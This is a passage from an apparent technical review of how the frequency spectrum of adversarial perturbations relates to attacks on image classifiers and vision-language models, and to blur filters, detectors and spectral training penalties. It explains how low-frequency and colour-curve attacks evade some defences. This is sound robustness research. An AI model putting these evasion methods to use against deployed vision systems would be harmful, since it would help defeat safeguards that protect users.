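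Paul and Chen's intuition does hold for some unusual budgets. If the budget capped the sum of the sizes of a perturbation's Fourier coefficients, a gradient made of one wave would allow 10 times as much damage as a gradient of the same length spread evenly over 100 waves. Under the budget that Faghri and colleagues studied, which caps each coefficient separately, the spread-out gradient would allow 10 times as much damage as the single wave. Standard robustness tests use neither budget.

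### Gradient size and margin

The size of the gradient relative to the margin affects how easy a network is to attack much more than the width of the gradient's spectrum does. To first order, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label has norm m/‖w‖₂, where m is the margin and w is its gradient, as in the DeepFool step. Consider two hypothetical networks that both classify an image with a margin of 10. The gradient of the first is a single wave with ℓ2 norm 5, and the gradient of the second is noise with ℓ2 norm 10. The smallest perturbation that changes the label then has norm 2 for the first network and 1 for the second, so the network with the narrow spectrum is twice as hard to attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is still 1.8 times as hard.

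The gradient's length alone doesn't determine how easy a network is to attack. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 10 makes the gradient 10 times as long, but the margin grows by the same factor, so the smallest successful perturbation stays the same. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) proposes using the size of the loss gradient to predict which images are vulnerable. This is more reasonable for comparing images within one network than for comparing networks whose outputs have different scales.

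Gradient sizes vary by far more than 13%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in common architectures with random initial weights, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels would therefore multiply the first-order damage of an ℓ∞ attack by seven. In trained networks, they found a one-to-one relation between average gradient size and vulnerability. Training past the point of minimum loss could improve accuracy, but it enlarged the gradients and severely reduced robustness.

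In tests by Benz and colleagues, the Boundary Attack needed ℓ2 perturbations 2.3 times as long for a ViT-B/16 as for a ResNet-50. To first order, spectral width can't explain this difference either.

The calculation could fail at larger perturbation budgets. Roth and colleagues found that in normally trained networks, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate close to the image. If narrow-band gradients change less along the attack's path than broad ones, PGD's steps would add up better and gain more than the formula predicts. One could test this by comparing the actual smallest adversarial perturbation with m/‖w‖₂ in networks with narrow and broad spectra.

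### When the attacker can't see the gradient

So far we have assumed that the attacker can compute the gradient. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs has to search for a good direction in which to perturb the input, and a narrow spectrum can make this search much shorter.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, studied the hardest version of this problem, in which the network returns only its predicted label. They proved that the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least ζ with the gradient is at most

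$$e^{-\zeta^2 n/2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 dimensions, so a random direction has about a one in 70 million chance of reaching a cosine similarity of at least ζ = 0.1 with the gradient. If the whole gradient lay in 300 of the 3,072 frequency coefficients, and the attacker knew which ones, about one in 24 random directions within those coefficients would reach the same similarity. Practical attacks use the result of each query instead of guessing blindly, but they also need fewer queries when there are fewer directions to search.

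But the attacker has to know the right band, and Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the guess is wrong. They first measured how much noise at each frequency raised the loss of several ImageNet networks. Their main attack starts with a perturbation whose frequencies match the variation in the clean image, which requires neither these measurements nor any other knowledge of the network. For comparison, they also tried starting with only the frequency to which a particular network is most sensitive.

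When the attack used a ResNet-50's own most sensitive frequency, its success rate on that network rose by 8.5 percentage points with 50 queries and by 5 points with 500. These gains are modest, amounting to 17 and 10 images in the study's usual test of 200. On a ViT, the success rate fell by 21 points when the attack used a frequency chosen for a different network, and by 8 and 5 points when a milder version followed another network's whole sensitivity profile.

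The ViT result shows that an attack is much less effective when the attacker guesses the wrong frequency. It doesn't show that ViTs are harder to attack through a narrow band, because Liu and colleagues don't report results for an attack at the ViT's own most sensitive frequency.

The correlations Liu and colleagues report suggest why the ResNet-50 benefited. In the brightness channel, where all the networks were most sensitive, the correlation between a network's sensitivity and the variation in clean images was 0.81 for a ViT-B/32 but only 0.03 for the ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues describe the correlation as strong for both networks, but for the ResNet-50 it is strong only in the two colour channels. A starting perturbation that matches the image is therefore already close to the ViT's sensitive frequencies, but has more room for improvement on the ResNet-50.

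A better search mostly reduces the number of queries needed. The table gives success rates in percent against a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). RayS and ADBA are earlier attacks that start from a uniform change to all pixels.

| Queries allowed | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

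The new attack also has a better search procedure, so not all of its advantage comes from frequency. In an ablation on a ViT with 500 queries, Liu and colleagues kept this procedure and changed only the starting point. The success rate was 70.5% when the attack started from random noise and 85.5% when it started from the image-matched frequencies. With 5,000 queries on the ResNet-50, all three attacks in the table succeeded on every image, so knowing the spectrum helps mainly when the attacker has few queries.

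### Transfer between networks

A transfer attack also lacks the target's gradient, but it has the gradient of another network. To first order, an ℓ2 perturbation δ of length ε raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta L\approx\varepsilon\,\|g_{\text{target}}\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between δ and the target's gradient. Two networks can have the same preferred band and still share no weakness, because a spectrum leaves out the positions of the waves. Two sine waves of the same frequency that are a quarter of a cycle apart have a cosine of zero. Two studies from 2026 nevertheless credit their success in transfer to the spectrum of their perturbations, and they favour different spectra.

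*Latent Transfer Attack* gives evidence that low-frequency perturbations transfer well between networks. Its attack changes the compressed code that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to represent pictures, and the generator's decoder turns these changes into mostly smooth, low-frequency perturbations. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled four transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best competing attack. Averaged over all nine networks, including the ResNet-50, the rates were 89.9% and 83.4%.

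The size of the perturbations, as well as their low frequencies, could explain this success. The attack enforces its ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 with a soft penalty, so the optimiser can exceed it. A perturbation within the budget would have a PSNR of at least 24 dB, but the reported average is 22.3 dB, which means at least 1.5 times as much energy as the budget allows. Some of this excess comes from the decoder, which doesn't reproduce even an unattacked image exactly.

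In the ablations, extra smoothing of the changes to the code reduced the average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%, but should have raised it if low frequencies were the whole explanation. However, the smoothing also increased the PSNR from 19.9 to 23.0 dB, which halves the perturbation's energy, so the smaller perturbation alone could explain the drop.

Kouni and colleagues argue that a perturbation should not concentrate on either low or high frequencies. They attribute their attack's success to its weighted budget, which spreads the energy over many overlapping wave patches. They think different architectures are sensitive to these patches. The table shows the percentage of perturbations computed on one network that fooled another, averaged over pairs of networks. The defended networks had adversarial training or similar protection. Fourier PGD is a PGD attack that works through the image's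 Fourier transform. The nominal budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kouni and colleagues | 74.5 | 63.4 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| AutoAttack | 33.6 | 30.9 | 90.1 | 44.4 |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8 | 32.1 | 74.2 | 46.0 |

These gaps are large, but the budgets are hard to compare. Kouni and colleagues sized their set of allowed perturbations to have the same volume as the ℓ∞ set, but in thousands of dimensions, equal volume does little to make budgets comparable. Stretching a set tenfold along 100 of 3,072 directions and shrinking it by about 7% along the others leaves its volume roughly unchanged, but gives an attack that uses the 100 directions 10 times the budget. It is unclear whether their set is this uneven. In their example images, the pictures altered by their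 attack are slightly closer to the originals than those from the other attacks, by a standard measure of structural similarity, which is evidence against an extreme imbalance.

Doubling the nominal budget on standard ImageNet networks raised AutoAttack's transfer rate from 33.6% to 44.0%, but the new attack's rate only from 74.5% to 75.4%. The two kinds of budget evidently scale differently. AutoAttack is also a weak baseline here because it is designed to fool the network it runs on. *Latent Transfer Attack* compared its attack with methods designed for transfer.

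The two studies have no competing attack in common and use different budgets, so comparing their success rates can't show whether low-frequency or spread-out perturbations work better. The studies also vary the perturbation without sorting the target networks by spectrum width. Their results therefore concern which perturbations transfer well, not whether a network with a narrow preferred band is easier to attack.

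## Whether attacks confined to other bands succeed

If a network were vulnerable only in the band where its PGD perturbations concentrate, filtering that band out of input images could protect it. Many early defences, such as JPEG compression, smoothing and coarser rounding of colour values, did roughly this. *Guessing Smart* (2018) pointed out that the leading defences of the time targeted high-frequency noise, and proposed smooth perturbations to get past them.

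Filtering fails as a defense if perturbations confined to the remaining frequencies also fool the network within the attacker's size limit. This can be tested with band-limited attacks but not inferred from the spectrum of ordinary PGD perturbations.

### Smooth perturbations against early defences

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, to the lowest DCT coefficients of ImageNet images. The table converts their mean squared errors into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value.

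| DCT indices allowed in each direction | Share of all coefficients | Success rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 224 | 100% | 100% | 1.3/255 |
| Lowest 28 | 1.6% | 100% | 2.1/255 |
| Lowest 14 | 0.4% | 95.5% | 3.2/255 |
| Lowest 7 | 0.1% | 56.0% | 3.2/255 |

When restricted to patterns of at most 14 cycles per image (the lowest 28 indices), the attack still fooled the network on every image, and its perturbations were only 1.6 times as long as those of the unrestricted attack. To first order, this ratio would mean that these few coefficients hold about 40% of the gradient's energy.

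This result casts further doubt on the low-frequency figures of Malik and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy at 16/255. A smooth perturbation with a typical change of 2.1/255 rarely moves any pixel by 16/255. Unless Malik and colleagues used a much narrower band, or the two networks differed a lot, their attack probably missed adversarial perturbations within that limit.

Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of queries that black-box attacks need. Random low-frequency noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than random noise across the whole spectrum, so a search restricted to low frequencies finds a useful direction sooner. When they restricted the Boundary Attack to low frequencies, the median number of queries fell about fourfold, to roughly 1,000. The restricted attack also worked against JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, and it fooled Google's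 Cloud Vision service with 1,000 queries.

Sharma and colleagues tested low-frequency attacks against the best defences from a 2017 NeurIPS competition. Each defence processes the image and then passes it to an adversarially trained network. The winner used a learned denoiser, and the others used random resizing, geometric transformations or median smoothing. Sharma and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images at 16/255 with a version of PGD that adds momentum. The low-frequency attack did about as well against the adversarially trained network as against a normally trained one. Adding the winning denoiser did not lower the attack's success rate.

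The attack restricted to low frequencies also succeeded more often than attacks restricted to equally large sets of middle, high or random frequencies. Against the adversarially trained network, it even beat the unrestricted attack when both took a single step. The unrestricted attack could have produced the same perturbation, so its disadvantage came from slower optimization, and after ten steps the two were about equal. Against the normally trained network, the restriction always lowered the success rate.

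Attacks on a defended network probably already use low frequencies. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compared two ImageNet models and found more low-frequency energy in perturbations against the adversarially trained one. Removing the high frequencies from an attack on such a network weakens it only slightly.

Sharma and colleagues did not find the same weakness in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. They attribute this to the small images, which have a narrower range of frequencies. Another possible reason is that Mądry and colleagues trained against multi-step PGD, while the ImageNet network trained on weaker perturbations transferred from other models.

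Smooth perturbations can be visible, which is a clear drawback for the attacker. Sharma and colleagues could see them at 16/255, and *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that people easily notice low-frequency changes even when the pixel norm is small. Guo and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but these were several times smaller.

### Attacks on one band at a time

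Comparing low frequencies with everything else leaves out most of the spectrum. In 2024, Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, divided it into rings and attacked each one separately. Their method, F-PGD, masks the Fourier transform of the gradient before each signed step:

$$g_f=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(g)\big),\qquad \delta_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_f)\big)$$

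The table shows the remaining ImageNet accuracy of a normally trained network, apparently a MobileNetV1, which classified 73.2% of clean images correctly. The rings extend past 112 cycles because diagonal patterns can be finer than horizontal or vertical ones.

| Band, in cycles per image | Share of all coefficients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 1.4% | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 30–45 | 7.0% | 5.2% |
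| 45–60 | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| 60–75 | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| 75–90 | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| 90–105 | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| 105–120 | 17.4% | 6.8% |
| 120–159 | 13.5% | 16.6% |

The attack succeeded in every band, including the lowest, which contains only 1.4% of the coefficients. It was weakest at the two ends of the spectrum, but even there it removed more than three quarters of the network's accuracy.

The sign step leaks energy out of each band, so the rows are less distinct than they look. For the lowest band, this energy may cause much of the damage. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore built a second version that drops the sign and the clipping and instead rescales the masked gradient so that the average change per step is α. Its perturbations stay inside the band, but single pixels can exceed the budget because the method limits only the average change.

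Zhang, Luo and colleagues ran the second version at 3/255 on a few images that networks can recognise from low frequencies alone. Attacks on the 0–15 band still produced wrong answers. The networks classified the attacked images correctly when they saw only the low frequencies, which contained the whole perturbation, but misclassified them once the higher frequencies were restored. The researchers conclude from these few hand-picked examples that networks rely on fine detail when it conflicts with coarse structure, and that a low-frequency attack disturbs how a network interprets that detail.

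F-PGD also succeeded at frequencies absent from a network's training images. A MobileNetV1 trained only on images filtered to 0–65 cycles reached 72.1% accuracy on such images, and an attack outside that range cut it to 1.7%. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where a DenseNet-121 trained on low-pass filtered images had very large margins at high frequencies. The results could differ because their perturbations were confined to the chosen band, while F-PGD's sign step can put energy back into the frequencies the network uses.

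*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether attacking several bands together works better than attacking one. The study divides each image into eight bands with wavelet packets, which split the frequency range in half repeatedly and record where in the image each pattern occurs. The attack uses only the network's output probabilities. It changes a few random coefficients in a band and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Band A is the lowest, B lies just above it, and C comes from the upper half of the spectrum.

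| Bands attacked | Success rate | Average queries | Average ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.5% | 182 | 1.79 |
| B | 63.7% | 263 | 2.20 |
| C | 82.2% | 219 | 1.94 |
| Two of the three | 90.7–98.7% | 216–271 | 2.27–2.66 |
| All three | 99.5% | 235 | 2.35 |

The combination succeeded most often, but its perturbations were 31% longer than those in band A alone. The attack has no fixed budget and never uses a coefficient twice, so it can run out of coefficients in a single band before the label changes. Three bands offer three times as many. Masks of equal size, like those of Sharma and colleagues, would have shown whether the mixture of frequencies matters or only the number of coefficients.

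Zhang, Zeng and colleagues chose the bands by comparing clean and attacked images within each band. The average cosine similarity was 0.65 in band B and 0.9996 in band A, so they concluded that attacks concentrate in bands like B. But natural images have most of their energy in the lowest band, A, so even a large perturbation there hardly changes the cosine similarity. Band A was the best single band to attack, despite its high similarity.

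### Two results from 2026 that seem to conflict

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, tested attacks on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255, and the low-frequency attacks left visible wavy patterns.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* found almost no difference in success rate between unrestricted, low-frequency and high-frequency attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, tested on multiple-choice questions about images. At 8/255, all three succeeded between 79% and 82% of the time.

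The budget probably explains most of the disagreement. If a low-frequency attack on CLIP needs eight times the budget of a high-frequency one to do the same damage, then a low-frequency attack at 8/255 should do about as much damage as a high-frequency one at 1/255. Ordinary PGD at 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 63.6% to 1.0%. So if Nie and colleagues had tested only at 8/255, both bands would have looked almost equally effective on CLIP too. This estimate extrapolates from a single comparison, and the ratio may well change with the budget.

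The Qwen attacks were also close to the ceiling. All three versions of PGD changed about 95% of the model's answers, which leaves little room for a difference between bands. Unoptimised random noise changed about half the answers in every band, while rotating the images changed only 12%. Because noise disturbs the model this easily, the test can't identify the weakest band, at least at this budget.

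The task may also contribute. A multiple-choice answer can flip when the model's preference shifts slightly between a few options, while CLIP's embedding has to move towards the wrong label, sometimes among 1,000 possible labels. The choice of model seems less important, but the evidence is limited. Nie and colleagues say the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same family, has the same weakness as CLIP. They support this by showing that their defence also helps Qwen2.5-VL, rather than by measuring its spectrum. Running both models at a series of budgets, starting well below 1/255, would separate these explanations.

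Even for CLIP, the preference for high frequencies is weaker when measured per coefficient. Nie and colleagues found that 5% to 11% of the gradient's energy was at low frequencies in four CLIP encoders, with 11% in the encoder they used most. If the low band ends at 30 cycles, as in one of their band-limited attacks, it contains 5.6% of the coefficients, so in that encoder these coefficients have about twice the average energy. The linear approximation predicts that a low-frequency ℓ2 attack needs about 2.8 times the budget of a high-frequency one. The observed factor of 8 is for ℓ∞ budgets and must have other causes as well, such as curvature of the loss.

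Nie and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why low-frequency attacks are inefficient. They define a force that pulls an image's embedding towards that of its blurred copy, and show that its inner product with a perturbation δ is about

$$-\|J P\delta\|_2^2$$

where P removes low frequencies and J is the Jacobian of the encoder. The result is negative for perturbations with high-frequency content that the encoder responds to. For a purely low-frequency perturbation, Pδ is zero and so is the inner product. The formula therefore shows that blurring opposes high-frequency attacks, but it doesn't show that low-frequency ones are weak.

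### Defences that rely on high-frequency attacks

Nie and colleagues built a defence on their finding that blurring changes the embedding of an attacked image much more than that of a clean one. The defence needs no retraining. It first computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and its blurred copy. If the similarity is at least 0.85, CLIP classifies the image as it is. Otherwise, the defence takes three PGD steps, with a budget of 4/255, to find a correction that moves the embedding towards the blurred copy's and away from the original's.

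The table gives average accuracy in percent on six general object datasets, with an attack budget of 4/255. APGD is the part of AutoAttack used. The fine-tuned version is a CLIP encoder that went through adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP on blurred images | 78.6 | 37.4 | 30.8 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
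| CLIP with the defence of Nie and colleagues | 78.7 | 78.0 | 66.4 |

These high figures come from attacks on plain CLIP, not on CLIP with the defence. On scene recognition, the defended model did better under PGD (43.8%) than on clean images (39.8%). PGD pushes the embedding away from the correct label, so a correction that moves away from the attacked embedding tends to lead back to that label. Nie and colleagues make a similar point, that attacked images carry information about the decision boundary. An attacker who took the defence into account would not help it in this way.

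Nie and colleagues varied the attack's goal and also tried a small adversarial patch in a corner of the image, but they report no attack on the whole defended system. The obvious one would add a loss term that keeps the similarity above 0.85, where the defence leaves the image unchanged. PGD could optimise this term directly because blurring is differentiable. Such an attack might need a larger budget, in which case the defence would still be of some use.

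One attack, made without knowledge of the defence, defeated it by adjusting the colour curves of the whole image, which blurring does not undo. Under this attack, accuracy on ImageNet was 3.7% with the defence and 2.2% without it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes perturbations in the middle and high frequencies and call colour changes a harder case.

The detector Corbino proposed in 2026 depends on a similar assumption. It flags an image when the ratio of its pixel-to-pixel energy to total energy exceeds a threshold. The user sets this threshold from clean images to get an acceptable rate of false alarms. Corbino tested only one photograph, so the actual false alarm rate is unknown. PGD only about doubled the ratio in that photograph, and pictures of gravel or foliage naturally have a high ratio.

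Corbino included a smooth perturbation, which hardly changed the ratio, to show that the detector responds to fine detail rather than to the size of a change. The same control also shows that the detector can miss smooth attacks. In a 227-pixel image, a wave of 14 cycles, the finest that Guo and colleagues allowed in their fully successful restricted attack, has about 1/27 as much energy in the differences between neighboring pixels as an equally strong pattern that alternates at every pixel.

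Corbino says that an attacker who knows about the detector could bring the ratio close to its clean value, but would succeed less often or need a larger perturbation budget. Corbino did not test this. An ordinary low-frequency attack, such as the one Guo and colleagues presented in 2018, would probably evade the detector even if the attacker did not know about it.

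## Whether changing the frequencies a network relies on makes it more robust

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, and the perturbations that still fool them usually lie at lower frequencies. This shift could be what makes the networks robust, or it could be a by-product of the training. Comparing trained networks can't show which explanation is right. Finding out requires changing the frequencies a network relies on, checking that they have changed, and measuring its robust accuracy under a strong attack.

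It is hard to test whether changing the frequencies a network relies on makes it more robust, because most ways of changing them change other things too. To first order, the success of a small ℓ2 attack depends on the gradient's length relative to the margin, not on the gradient's spectrum. So if a training method changes the spectrum and also shortens the gradient, the shorter gradient may fully explain the gain in robustness.

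### Noise, fog and contrast

The earliest evidence for a causal role comes from corrupted images rather than attacks. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared three wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, one trained normally, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one trained adversarially. The study added a wave of a single frequency to each test image and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The normally trained network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the very lowest.

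They saw the same trade-off on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur, weather effects and other damage. They also trained a network with a low-pass filter in front of it, which forces the network to use coarse structure. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severity levels.

| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
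| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Low-pass filter in front | 92.4 | 74.5 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 69.2 |

Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect coarse structure. The last row is the most important because the filter changes frequency reliance directly and, like the two training methods, helps on noise and blur but hurts on fog and low contrast.

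The pattern doesn't always hold. Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that had the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than coarse structure because so much of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies.

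They also warned against expecting a change in the frequencies a network relies on to protect it from attacks. Their ordinary network made errors under random noise at nearly every frequency, so they argued that an attacker who searched only the low frequencies would easily find errors there too. Experiments with band-limited attacks have since confirmed this on several networks.

### Penalties on the gradient's spectrum

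A more direct intervention is to penalise the input gradient for having the wrong spectrum. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, defined a score for how far the gradient leans towards low frequencies. For one row of Fourier magnitudes M₁, …, M_l, ordered from low to high, it is

$$\log B_{\text{low}}=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\alpha_i\log M_i$$

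where the weights α fall evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. For a whole image, they add up the products B over all rows and columns before taking the logarithm. Training then minimises the usual loss minus λ log B_low.

Because the weights add up to zero, multiplying the gradient by a constant leaves the score unchanged. The penalty therefore depends on the shape of the spectrum and not on the gradient's length, which makes it nearly a clean test of whether changing the frequencies matters. By the first-order argument, the penalty shouldn't make a network much more robust unless the gradient's length or the margin also changes.

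The results are consistent with this. The table shows accuracy in percent for a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The budget is 8/255, and PGD uses 50 steps and 10 restarts. GradAlign is an earlier method that keeps the gradient's direction similar across the perturbation budget.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with the frequency penalty | 93.1 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
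| FGSM | 84.8 | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, with the frequency penalty | 79.9 | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| FGSM, with GradAlign | 80.1 | 54.3 | 47.0 |
| PGD | 79.3 | 54.0 | 49.6 |

Without adversarial training, the penalty moved the gradient towards lower frequencies but gave no protection. The test isn't decisive, since a small gain can't show up in an accuracy of 0%, and Chan and colleagues used a light penalty because heavier ones made the network worse overall. The FGSM results are more informative, and they show no gain either.

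With FGSM training, the penalty raised PGD accuracy from almost nothing to 46.3%. The network trained with FGSM alone had suffered catastrophic overfitting, which anti-aliased pooling and GradAlign can also prevent. GradAlign doesn't use frequency and does slightly better here. Most likely, the penalty stabilises a fast training method, and several other constraints on the gradient would do the same. The penalty was less reliable on SVHN, where PGD accuracy averaged 19.6% with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, compared with 56.8% for PGD training.

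Chan and colleagues also reversed the sign of the penalty, to push the gradient towards high frequencies during FGSM training, and report that this worsened robustness to PGD. This is weak evidence, because the FGSM-trained networks already had at most about 0.5% accuracy under PGD on all four datasets. The ordinary penalty had a clearer effect on damaged images. On CIFAR-10, adding it to FGSM training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 69.4% to 76.6% but lowered accuracy in fog from 63.0% to 56.6%.

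Krishnamachari and colleagues shifted the frequencies a network relies on much further by penalizing gradient energy outside a chosen third of the spectrum. On CIFAR-10 images filtered down to about 5 cycles, a ResNet-50 trained with the low-frequency version of the penalty was 78.3% accurate, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy on unfiltered images fell from 94.9% to 87.1%. They tested the benefits on filtered and corrupted images and used PGD only to study the spectra of perturbations, so it remains open whether such a large shift protects against attack.

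Their results cast doubt on the explanation of the fog problem. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, in moderate fog, the ordinary network was 44.6% accurate, the low-frequency one 46.7%, and an adversarially trained one 13.7%. Relying on low frequencies evidently doesn't always make a network weak to fog. But their low third extends to 37 cycles per image, and the adversarially trained network may depend on a much narrower range at the bottom of it.

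### Low-pass filters inside the network

Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, found that high frequencies build up in the feature maps of a ResNet-18 towards the end of each stage (a group of layers at one resolution). They put a filter at these points. If x is the feature map and x̂ its blurred copy, the module outputs

$$\alpha\,\hat{x}+(1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x})$$

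The network learns a separate α between 0.5 and 1 for each channel, so it can favour coarse structure but never fine detail. Bu and colleagues used the module only with adversarial training. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean and robust accuracy, and AWP also perturbs the weights during training.

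| Network and training | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18, AWP | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| Wide ResNet, AWP | 53.9 | 55.2 |

The module helped in every case, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. With ordinary PGD training on the ResNet-18, it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points.

An ablation in the same study makes it doubtful that frequency explains all of this. If α is fixed at 0.5, the formula gives x/2 at any blur strength, so the module halves the features without changing their mix of frequencies. This version scored 53.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 54.8% for the version with learned weights. The network without any module scored 52.5% in the TRADES experiment, which seems to have used the same settings. If so, more than half of the gain appeared without any change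 in the mix of frequencies. A version with α = 0.1, which favours fine detail, still reached 53.2%.

Bu and colleagues also varied the filter's cutoff. Halving it once and then again raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.1% to 49.7% and then 50.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.3%. One would expect this steady rise if the cutoff affects robustness, but the total gain is only one percentage point.

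### Brain-aligned networks and the human channel

The perturbations that fool networks hardly affect people, so some researchers train networks to respond to images more as the brain does. This improves robustness, and one proposed reason is that these networks rely more on low frequencies. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to Li and colleagues (2023), who found this reliance in networks aligned with brain activity. Li and colleagues also made an ordinary network more robust by putting a fixed blur in front of it, but the blur changes the gradients that a white-box attacker follows, so part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. Jang and Tong imitated human visual development by training on images with varying amounts of blur.

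In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies people use to identify objects. They showed 14 people low-contrast grey photographs from 16 categories, such as dog, car and clock, and added noise confined to one octave at a time. For each octave they found the noise level at which accuracy dropped to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to these thresholds. The curve describes the observer's channel, the range of frequencies where noise interferes with recognition. They ran the same test on 76 networks.

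The human channel was one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves wide for a ViT-B to 6.0 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise therefore disrupts the networks at some frequencies where it doesn't disrupt people.

Among adversarially trained networks, the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity to noise together explained 66% of the variance in robustness. But these networks were about ten versions of one ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, and with ten networks, three sets of random numbers would explain a third of the variance on average. The PGD budget was also very large, at 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. Across all 76 networks, most of which had very little robustness left, only peak sensitivity was significantly related to robustness.

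One result also fits poorly with the idea that networks should become more like people. Stronger adversarial training made the ResNet-50 more robust but widened its channel, moving it further from the human one. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that "networks with narrower channels might be more robust", mainly because people have narrow channels and resist attacks. They say further experiments are needed to show whether the relation between channel width and robustness is causal.

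### Training a network to prefer a band

Shao and colleagues carried out such an experiment, starting with seven ResNet-18s from their earlier work. Each had learned to classify 50 ImageNet categories while its last layer before the classifier was trained to match activity in one region of the human visual cortex, recorded as people looked at photographs in a scanner. The regions ranged from V1, the first cortical stage, to TO, a late region involved in recognising objects. Networks matched to later regions were more robust. Control networks, which matched random noise or brain responses to the wrong images, didn't get this benefit.

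They computed the PGD spectrum of each network and compared the share of energy in each octave with how much more robust the network was than an unguided one. The table shows the rank correlations across ten networks, seven guided and three controls, for the bands where the relation was significant.

| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
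| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 in this table, though striking, doesn't establish that networks become robust by using the human channel. The shares of energy must add up to 100%, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere, and the correlations aren't independent of each other. More important, brain guidance changes many properties of a network at once, and all of them may grow along the same sequence of brain regions.

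To test the two candidate bands directly, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18s without any brain data and replaced some of the training images with partly scrambled ones. Scrambling alters the phase φ of each wave but not its strength:

$$\phi'=\angle\big(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

φ_r is a random phase, and the mask M is 1 in the band to preserve and 0 elsewhere, with a gradual transition. The shapes in the image survive only inside the chosen band. Because the strengths don't change, the scrambled image has the same energy at each frequency as the original, unlike a blurred image.

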